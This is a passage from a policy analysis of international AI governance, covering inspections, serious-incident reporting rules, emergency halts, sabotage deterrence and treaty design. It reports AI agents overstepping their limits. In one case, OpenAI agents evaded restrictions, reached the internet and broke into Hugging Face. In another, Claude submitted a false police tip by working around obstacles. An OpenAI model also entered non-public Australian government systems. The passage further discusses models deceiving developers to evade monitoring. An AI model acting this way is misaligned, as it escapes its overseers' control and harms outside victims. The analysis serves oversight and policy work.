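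Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had good reason to worry about inspections. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the US had used UN weapons inspections as cover for spying on the country.

For AI, the danger of inspections depends on what inspectors see. Counting chips reveals little about how a company trains its models, but an inspector who reads the training code could leave with ideas worth years of research. An attacker could also use a list of data centres to choose targets, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow countries to bomb some data centres.

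Inspectors also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and that in May others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive. An international agency with secrets from every leading laboratory would attract much more capable attackers.

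Inspections can be designed to confirm a fact without revealing much else. The New START treaty let the US and Russia cover the warheads on a missile while inspectors counted them. A chip's location signal can similarly show which region the chip is in without giving an address. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models in a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, so that inspectors would learn the test result without seeing the model's weights. NVIDIA's chips already offer a version of this, though it might not withstand an attack by a determined government.

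Another design adds a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that reveals or responds to tampering. The processor could confirm that the chip was doing its declared job without showing anyone the details. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

These devices don't remove the need for trust, because China and the US would each worry about secret functions in a processor the other had made. Both would have to examine the design and take random samples apart. Ansari suggests that tampering need not be impossible, as long as inspectors could detect it afterwards. That is a more realistic goal, and the IAEA already uses seals in this way, but detection is useful only if there is still time to react.

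### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included chief executives and chief scientists. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a set level of capability.

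The letter asked for both technical tools and tools of governance. According to Fortune (2026), a slowdown would need a way to verify that it was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at once. The signatories face a prisoner's dilemma themselves, and wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

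This makes the request easier to grant than most proposals for international control. The Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI, but it could pay for research on secure processors without accepting any limit on American companies. The same tools would help it check whether exported chips had ended up in China. If a government developed them and never signed an agreement, it would have wasted some money, but that is a much smaller problem than wanting an agreement during a crisis and having no way to verify it.

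The tools that take longest to build need an early start. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If engineers had started on the day the letter appeared, the meters would be widespread between early 2032 and mid-2034. Governments could train inspectors and agree on camera locations within a few months.

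## Reporting serious incidents and deciding what to do in an emergency

An AI agent can escape at any time, including between planned inspections. The people who can limit the damage then need to know quickly, and someone needs the authority to stop the model. A serious incident here means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or escapes its developer's control, which is broader than most legal definitions.

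### From detection to publication

Handling an incident takes seven steps. AI laws set deadlines mainly for notification, so the other deadlines here are suggestions.

| Step | Who acts | By when | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer's monitoring team | Continuously | The victim notices first |
| Classify | A named safety officer | Within hours | Staff treat an escape as a routine fault |
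| Notify | The developer tells the regulator and anyone affected | 24 hours if the danger continues, otherwise 72 | The regulator learns from the news |
| Share | The regulator warns other governments | A day after the report | Foreign victims get no warning |
| Convene | The regulator calls in the developer, victims and outside experts | A day after the report | Nobody knows who is in charge |
| Decide | An official with legal power to order a halt | At that meeting | The model keeps running by default |
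| Publish | The developer and the regulator | A summary in 30 days, a full account in 90 | Another company has the same accident |

### What companies must report, and when

| Rule | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
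| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
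| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
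2. A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a spy copied the weights of the best model in California, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft under state law until someone got hurt as a result. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have five days to report it. The final version of New York's law largely follows California's definition, so its shorter deadline probably doesn't close this gap.

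Under all three rules, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can take months to notice that one has escaped and still report on time.

California's reporting form has to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. It doesn't have to ask who else is affected or whether the danger continues, which an emergency official would want to know first. The EU's Code is better on this point because a company must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. California also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer to do so.

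### The breach of Hugging Face

The events behind the breach began in May 2026, when agents running on a model that OpenAI used only internally got around their restrictions, communicated with one another and reached the internet, according to Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, at least five weeks later. Its response happened to cut off the agents' communications, which the response team didn't know about. By 8 July the agents were communicating again, and they went on to break into Hugging Face. METR found that more than 700 agents took part.

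Detection was slow, but failing to classify the incident correctly was probably worse. On 5 July OpenAI had three days to stop the test, but its team didn't recognise what it was looking at. No notification rule could have fixed that directly, although an outside expert reading a report might have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated were online.

Hugging Face announced the break-in the following week without saying who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible (*OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026) and published a detailed account on 26 August.

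California's officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The law's clause on deception comes closest to covering the breach, since the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but it applies only if the evasion also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. The EU's Code covers cyberattacks, but the AI Act may not apply to a research model that its developer never put on the European market.

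Even if all three rules had applied, with their reporting periods starting on 5 July, the deadlines would have been days apart. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 8 July, by which time the agents were communicating again. The EU's deadline would have been 10 July. California's would have been 20 July, after Hugging Face had announced the attack and one day before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

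Experts also disagree about whether OpenAI lost control of the agent. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. A lawyer could use the same argument to avoid reporting an incident. A better trigger for reporting would be factual, such as whether the model entered a computer system without the system owner's permission.

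OpenAI has proposed something close to this. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI's definition would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the escape in May, which first affected OpenAI's own systems. The monitoring duty may be the more valuable part of the proposal because it would help to start the reporting period sooner.

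State officials could still act without a reporting rule. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). But the lawsuit came nearly four months after the hack, which is too late to warn other potential victims.

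### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, during an exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. Anthropic also briefed the White House on this and other cases involving government agencies, and published its report on 9 October.

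None of the three rules would have required a report, because the tip caused no death, injury or serious damage. That threshold is reasonable for an emergency rule, since a regulator that received a report of every mistaken web form within 72 hours would soon stop reading the reports. The police still needed to know, because a convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. A developer should have to tell the owner of any affected system promptly, however small the harm.

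Small incidents can also reveal the causes of large ones. Anthropic wrote that most of the behaviour it reported came from "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. OpenAI named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the Hugging Face breach. A regulator with both sets of reports could have spotted the pattern and warned other developers.

Aviation has a separate system for such near misses. American pilots can report them confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalise an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI developers could report minor incidents in a monthly batch, with similar protection. The protection should not cover concealment or incidents that hurt someone.

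### Warning other countries

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

California's law wouldn't reliably get a warning to Australia. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), state officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Foreign governments are not on that list, and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

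The Paris Call has a wider scope. Its signatories commit to sharing information and building early-warning systems, and the text covers serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". In Government.nl's copy, however, they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text includes no deadline or contact office. Neither the US nor Australia signed it, so OpenAI was the only signatory involved in the Australian case.

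The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would link the two countries with the most frontier developers. Each government's announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), covers it in one sentence. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

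Three basic matters remained undecided in public as of mid-November:

- **What triggers an alert.** Neither government has said which incidents count. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the same gap when the White House announced the channel.
- **Who staffs it.** A diplomat might not understand the incident, while an engineer might lack authority to speak for the government.
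- **What follows.** The receiving government has no agreed duty to reply, investigate or hold back from retaliating.

The last gap is the most dangerous. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company's systems. Washington calls to explain, but an attacker would also claim it was an accident. The explanation would be more credible if it included details that helped China find and stop the agent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects cooperation to start with technical information that isn't sensitive, and warns that distrust could hinder even this.

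The American and Chinese armed forces already have a group for crisis communication, which met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The new channel could draw on that group's experience, but an AI accident would probably start in a company, and the armed forces might be among the last to hear of it. A line also works only if someone is willing to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Monthly test messages would be an easy way to start building it.

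### How nuclear and health alerts work

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident after Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later, on 27 October 1986. A government must notify countries at risk "forthwith", say what happened, where and when, and then send updates. Each party also names a contact point that is always available.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no deadline in hours, and it depends on a government admitting that an accident happened. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident there was the source, and no country gave notice under the convention.

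Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. It must report any event that meets at least two of four criteria: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice.

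This test works before anyone knows how much harm an event will do. If the questions were about AI instead of disease, the Hugging Face breach would meet the test because of its surprise and spread alone, although it injured nobody. The Philadelphia tip would probably not meet it. The US and China could agree on four such questions much faster than on a complete list of incidents.

The WHO may also act on other sources and ask a government to confirm a report, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, the WHO picked up public reports of pneumonia in Wuhan. It asked China for information the next day and got a reply on 3 January. The rule didn't guarantee a prompt reply, but the WHO didn't have to wait for China to come forward. An AI body should have the same right to act on reports from victims, because they may come forward first, as Hugging Face did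 when it spoke publicly before OpenAI.

### Who can order a halt

Whoever is watching a dangerous test should be the first person able to stop it. An operator at an American nuclear plant can shut down the reactor without the owner's permission. An engineer at an AI company should have the same right and be protected from punishment for a false alarm.

Some halts need no human judgement. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%. They did so four times in March 2020, and nobody had to make the decision during a panic. A developer could similarly have every agent in a closed test stopped automatically as soon as one reached the internet. OpenAI's agents might still have hidden their connection, so the alarm would have to be outside their control.

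A regulator should step in when the company won't act or when the danger extends beyond the company. It should normally start with the narrowest measure that works. For example, it should disconnect a model from the internet before withdrawing it from hospitals and businesses that depend on it. No foreign government or international body can currently order an American laboratory to stop, but foreign governments can block the laboratory's traffic, cut off its access to their markets or ask the US government to act.

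Officials should be able to order a short halt to a model on thin evidence, but a long halt should require either better evidence or a much worse danger. Suppose stopping a model costs $10 million a day, and a halt would prevent $1 billion in damage if the alarm is real. A one-day halt is worth it if there is more than a 1% chance that the alarm is real. A 14-day halt costs $140 million, so the chance has to exceed 14%. For a 90-day halt, it has to exceed 90%. If the possible damage is $100 billion, even the 90-day halt is worth it when the chance exceeds 0.9%.

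### How emergency powers end

Leaders tend to keep emergency powers when renewing them is easy. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept it in force for more than 45 years by renewing it each year.

South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to extend after the first extension. The emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%. Each extension can last at most three months. Similarly, an AI law could let a regulator halt a model for a few days and a court extend the halt for a few weeks, but require the legislature to approve any further extension.

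An automatic end date creates a risk, because the model may be just as dangerous when the order expires. Before then, the developer should have to show that it has found the cause, fixed it and let an outside evaluator repeat the test that went wrong. The halt should end early if the developer can show this; otherwise, the regulator can take that failure to the court as evidence for an extension.

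## Enforcing, revising and leaving an agreement

No court can make the United States or China obey a halt, so a government will keep an agreement on AI only while it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain.

### When cheating pays

In the racing game, deterring a developer from racing required the chance of detection, q, times the penalty, p, to be greater than the 1 point the developer gained by racing. If a government gains g by cheating and keeps it even when caught, qp has to be greater than g. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 25, the chance of detection has to be above 40%, since 0.4 × 25 = 10. With a penalty of 12.5 it has to be above 80%, and with a penalty of 10 or less even certain detection isn't enough.

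Deterrence requires a lower chance of detection if catching the cheater also stops its project. The government then gains g only when it escapes detection, so complying is better when q exceeds g/(g + p). With the same gain and penalty, the chance of detection only has to exceed 10/35, or about 29%.

A decisive lead in AI could make the gain from breaking an agreement far larger than any ordinary penalty. Suppose a government values such a lead at 1,000. If it would keep the lead after getting caught, a penalty of 25 can't deter it, however good the inspectors are. If other countries would try to stop the project, they would have to succeed about 98% of the time to deter it. Sanctions might also fail because they take years to hurt, and by then a government with superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore them.

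Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be worth that much. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even a superintelligence might fail to disable all of a rival's nuclear arsenal, and that the rival could launch dozens of surviving warheads in reply. But some leaders may still believe that the winner takes everything, and they will act on that belief.

Other governments then have to stop a secret project early or make the prize look smaller. The prize would look smaller if the benefits of AI were shared, if countries had defences that let them survive coming second, or if governments feared losing control of the AI. For example, a government that saw a 50% chance of winning 1,000 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000 in a disaster would expect to gain nothing by cheating.

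### Chips, markets, benefits and sanctions

Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on compliance, for both companies and countries, under the Secure Chips Agreement. The threat of losing access is strong against a country that needs several more years of deliveries to build AGI, but weak against one that already has enough chips to rush to AGI, which is the country others would worry about most. Closing markets to a country that cheats has the same flaw, and it also hurts the countries that close them.

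Scher and colleagues propose attracting members with benefits such as security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Withholding a benefit is easier than imposing a punishment, since the other members only have to stop providing it. But how much a cheater loses depends on how long the benefit would have continued. If the benefit is worth 5 units a year and the agreement has five years left, a cheater risks losing 25. In the last year it risks only 5, which won't deter a country that would gain 10 by cheating. The benefits should therefore continue after the limits end, at least for countries that kept to them.

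Sanctions can change a determined government's behaviour, but slowly. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's oil exports roughly halved, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The deal's enforcement clause let a participating government bring back UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

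An AI agreement could copy this clause, with penalties that start automatically when inspectors report a serious violation, unless members vote to stop them. The penalties would work better against Brazil than against the US or China, whose trade most countries can't afford to lose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that countries have no way to switch off one another's chips, and expects that a great power that cheats would mainly suffer damage to its reputation. But a government would care less about its reputation if it expected that it would soon no longer need other countries' cooperation.

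### The threat of sabotage

If penalties are too weak or too slow, rivals can still attack the project. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in 2025 that great powers would do this anyway. A state whose rival was about to build superintelligence would fear domination if the rival kept control of it and disaster if the rival lost control. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

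The threatened attacks would escalate from covert sabotage of a training run to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks suggests that a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people could serve as a trigger, or red line. MAIM can work without a treaty, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) also presents it as a route to one. States that can disable each other's projects have a reason to accept inspections and a way to enforce an agreement.

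Critics doubt that a state could tell when a rival had crossed the red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford argues that the line is harder to recognise than the trigger in nuclear deterrence, which is a nuclear attack. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, raises a similar problem in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He expects AI to take over AI research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. He also finds the argument for inspections circular. The threat of attack is supposed to make a rival open its laboratories, but the threat isn't credible unless the state making it can already see what the rival is doing.

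Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Early, mild sabotage could also show a rival where the threshold is.

A vague limit works only if each side can see roughly how close the other is to it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. METR's work at Anthropic supports this. Even with nearly an employee's access, METR could only roughly measure the pace of progress there. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less, and might have to decide whether to bomb a target based on that limited information.

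Sabotage might also achieve too little. Abecassis notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the US nor China could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects also became hard to hack, the whole arrangement would depend on missiles.

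Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. Delaney adds that China might only have to claim to have planted malicious code in an American model, because the US would then hesitate to trust that model with weapons. Delay may also be enough when leads are short. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so sabotage that delayed American companies by six months would remove most of it. But China would have to keep up the sabotage, and the US could respond in kind.

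Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, on a problem of incentives. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well try to finish it. This makes p zero in the formula for a project that others can stop, so deterrence works only if sabotage is certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a racing state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its sites and would reveal its hostile intentions. That puts p above zero, but p may still be small compared with a prize of 1,000.

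MAIM could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stand ready to strike first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for this danger and say that agreed escalation ladders, talks and inspections would reduce it. They are right that a frightened government might attack a data centre even without a MAIM policy. But adopting the policy creates further problems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from criminals but weak enough to let rival states in. Few companies could set their security at that level even if they wanted to.

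Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that all this would slow AI by at least six months. This is the product of a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that the US would then back down. These inputs are personal judgements. Raising each by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten points would give 15%. Even 39% is too low for a government to rely on.

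Mazarr proposes that the US and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and put their effort into intelligence gathering, dispersed data centres and stronger public infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. This approach lowers g, because coming first is worth less if the country in second place can defend itself. It depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps. If one country pulled ahead within months, its rivals might not have time to adapt.

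Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to chip factories or large concentrations of chips. This seems the most sensible version, because inspectors can count chips and a government would have longer to respond. But it would also restrict AI projects long before anyone had shown that they were dangerous.

### Whether treaties work

Most treaties rely on milder means, and researchers have measured how well some of them work. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise their team's 2022 review in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved. Of these, 82 reported results in enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview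 with Poirier.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security showed no measurable benefit, and some may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child saw increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments gained diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences afterwards.

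Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. That result fits the compliance condition, even if it looks discouraging for anyone who wants AI inspectors. If p is zero, qp is zero however high inspectors raise q.

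Trade treaties may work because they partly enforce themselves. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has something to lose if another stops complying. Human rights treaties lack this exchange, because a government that tortures its own citizens takes nothing from its neighbours. A limit on AI training is closer to disarmament, where every country has an interest in what the others do and independent inspection matters more. Drafters could make an AI agreement more like a trade treaty by promising chips to countries that keep the limits.

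These results apply only loosely to AI. None of the 53 treaties limited AI, and the review left out agreements between just two countries, including the American–Soviet arms treaties, which are the nearest precedents for a deal between the US and China. A treaty can also show no measurable effect because researchers had too little data, especially when it is meant to prevent something as rare as a nuclear war. Governments choose which treaties to join and how strictly to enforce them, so treaties with penalties may succeed partly because their members already meant to comply.

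Expulsion would also work differently for AI. A country expelled from a trade agreement loses access to markets, but expulsion from an agreement to limit AI training would free a country from those limits. The threat of expulsion would therefore deter a country only if membership gave it something it wanted.

Treaties negotiated among fewer countries did better, which is a reason to start with a small group. Poirier suggests that countries in a small group may have more in common and feel more accountable to one another. The US and China would still need help from the chipmaking countries.

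### When the limits should end

Most proposals for limiting AI include little about how the limits would end. Finke's July 2026 paper examines this question for a hypothetical agreement in which NATO's members and China have capped the compute that developers may use for training. None of the nine weapons and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed has a condition that would end the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms are mostly for members that want to leave early. The lack of an end condition hardly matters for a ban on biological weapons, which the world can do without forever, but limits on AI that lasted too long could delay new medicines.

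An end date is the easiest condition to check, but developers could spend the final year buying chips and preparing a training run to start the day after it. Japan made similar preparations for the end of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. Japan's notice of withdrawal in 1934 ended the treaty for all parties at the end of 1936. By then Japanese engineers were designing the battleship Yamato, nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed.

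The limits could instead end after several years without a serious AI incident. But a company or government that wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. A good safety record under strict limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them. A test of safety measures would be more relevant, though it can give false confidence. Finke describes a safeguard that testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to break, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When anyone could try, several people did so within five days.

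Finke would postpone choosing the conditions for raising the compute cap, because nobody can yet write one that is both accurate and hard to manipulate. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and governments would decide whether to accept them. If governments couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

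Leaving the decision to governments is realistic, but this design favours any government that wants to race again. It could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to lapse. Scher and colleagues instead keep the limits in place by default. The limits could last for decades, until researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Their Executive Council decides by consensus, so one member could keep the limits in place after everyone else thought them unnecessary.

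Continuing the limits by default seems safer, because the world can recover from a few years of slower progress more easily than from a loss of control. A supermajority vote could replace the single veto, so that the limits would end if, say, two-thirds of members voted to lift them. Governments that fear getting stuck in the agreement would still want a way to leave on their own.

### How a country leaves

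Under the law of treaties, a country usually can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause. In practice nobody could hold a great power to such a treaty, and many governments would refuse to sign one. Finke would let a country leave an AI agreement because of extraordinary events, mainly in case a state outside the agreement was catching up.

Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving, so that a member could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had got enough chips to match the leading members. The outsider would still have to build a data centre for the chips, and the fastest large one so far took about four months. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had shorter notice periods.

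The countries that remain would want a much longer notice period. A member with 100,000 chips could prepare its code and data during the notice period, start training on the day it left and finish a 10^26 FLOP run 29 days later, at the chip speed assumed earlier. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this by requiring a year's notice and making the country give up its large chip clusters before it leaves. A leader who felt threatened by an outsider would find those terms hard to accept.

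A state can also use notice of withdrawal as a bargaining tool. In March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out, after the US had agreed to talks. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. Many governments still don't accept that it left lawfully, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

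An AI agreement could close this loophole by treating a suspended withdrawal notice as cancelled, so that the country would have to restart the full notice period. It could also prevent a country from leaving while inspectors are investigating it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a comparable rule, under which a country at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war is over. Inspectors should stay until the last day of the notice period, since that is when a departing government has most to hide.

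Some governments will stop complying with an agreement without formally withdrawing from it. The pandemic halted inspections under New START in March 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return. In February 2023 it announced that it was suspending its participation in the treaty, which still had three years to run. Members of an AI agreement should treat a refusal to admit inspectors as notice of withdrawal and start preparing for it immediately.

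### Keeping the rules up to date

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, about 51 months after it opened for signature in January 1993. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, it estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double about 14 times in 51 months, becoming some 16,000 times longer. The trend may not last that long, so this is only a comparison of speeds, but it shows that a treaty with fixed numbers could be badly out of date before it took effect.

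Governments can bring a treaty into force quickly. The nuclear notification treaty took effect a month after they adopted it. But they often take longer. The parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty adopted a protocol on illicit tobacco in 2012, and it took effect only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

| Legal step | Time taken | AI doublings at 3.6 months each |
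|---|---|---|
| Tobacco protocol, from adoption to force | About 70 months | 19 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from signature to force | About 51 months | 14 |
| Adding Novichok nerve agents to that convention's list, from the Salisbury attack to force | 27 months | 7 or 8 |
| Tightening an existing limit under the Montreal Protocol, from formal notice to force | 6 months | Fewer than 2 |

Members can revise an agreement more quickly when they don't need a new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in an annex, which its members can change without each parliament ratifying the change. After someone used a Novichok agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members added Novichok agents to the list, with effect from June 2020. The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covers if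 the parties can't reach consensus. The new limits bind every party. An AI agreement could put its compute thresholds and list of approved training methods in an annex with the same rule.

Scheduled reviews make governments reconsider the rules but can't make them agree. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. Five years would be nearly 17 doublings. An automatic expiry date puts more pressure on governments, because the rule ends if they do nothing, but this helps anyone who wants the rule gone. Expiry is therefore better suited to emergency powers than to limits on training.

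Delegating updates avoids most of this bargaining. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the compute threshold without a new law. Parliament or the member governments can object, normally within three months. The paper suggests that an expert panel could use broad capability tests to set each new threshold. For example, if developers could reach last year's best score with a quarter of the compute, the panel would cut the threshold to a quarter of its previous level.

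The treaty could even lower its compute limit automatically, so that a government opposed to a cut would have to win a vote to stop it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3×10^23 after one year and 1.1×10^23 after two to keep capabilities constant.

Governments should decide whether to raise a limit because AI has become safer. A panel can measure how much compute a given score requires, but whether people should accept a more dangerous technology is a political question. Governments could also cap the panel's power, for instance by letting it change a threshold by no more than a factor of ten in a year. Few legislatures would delegate the power to change thresholds without such a cap.

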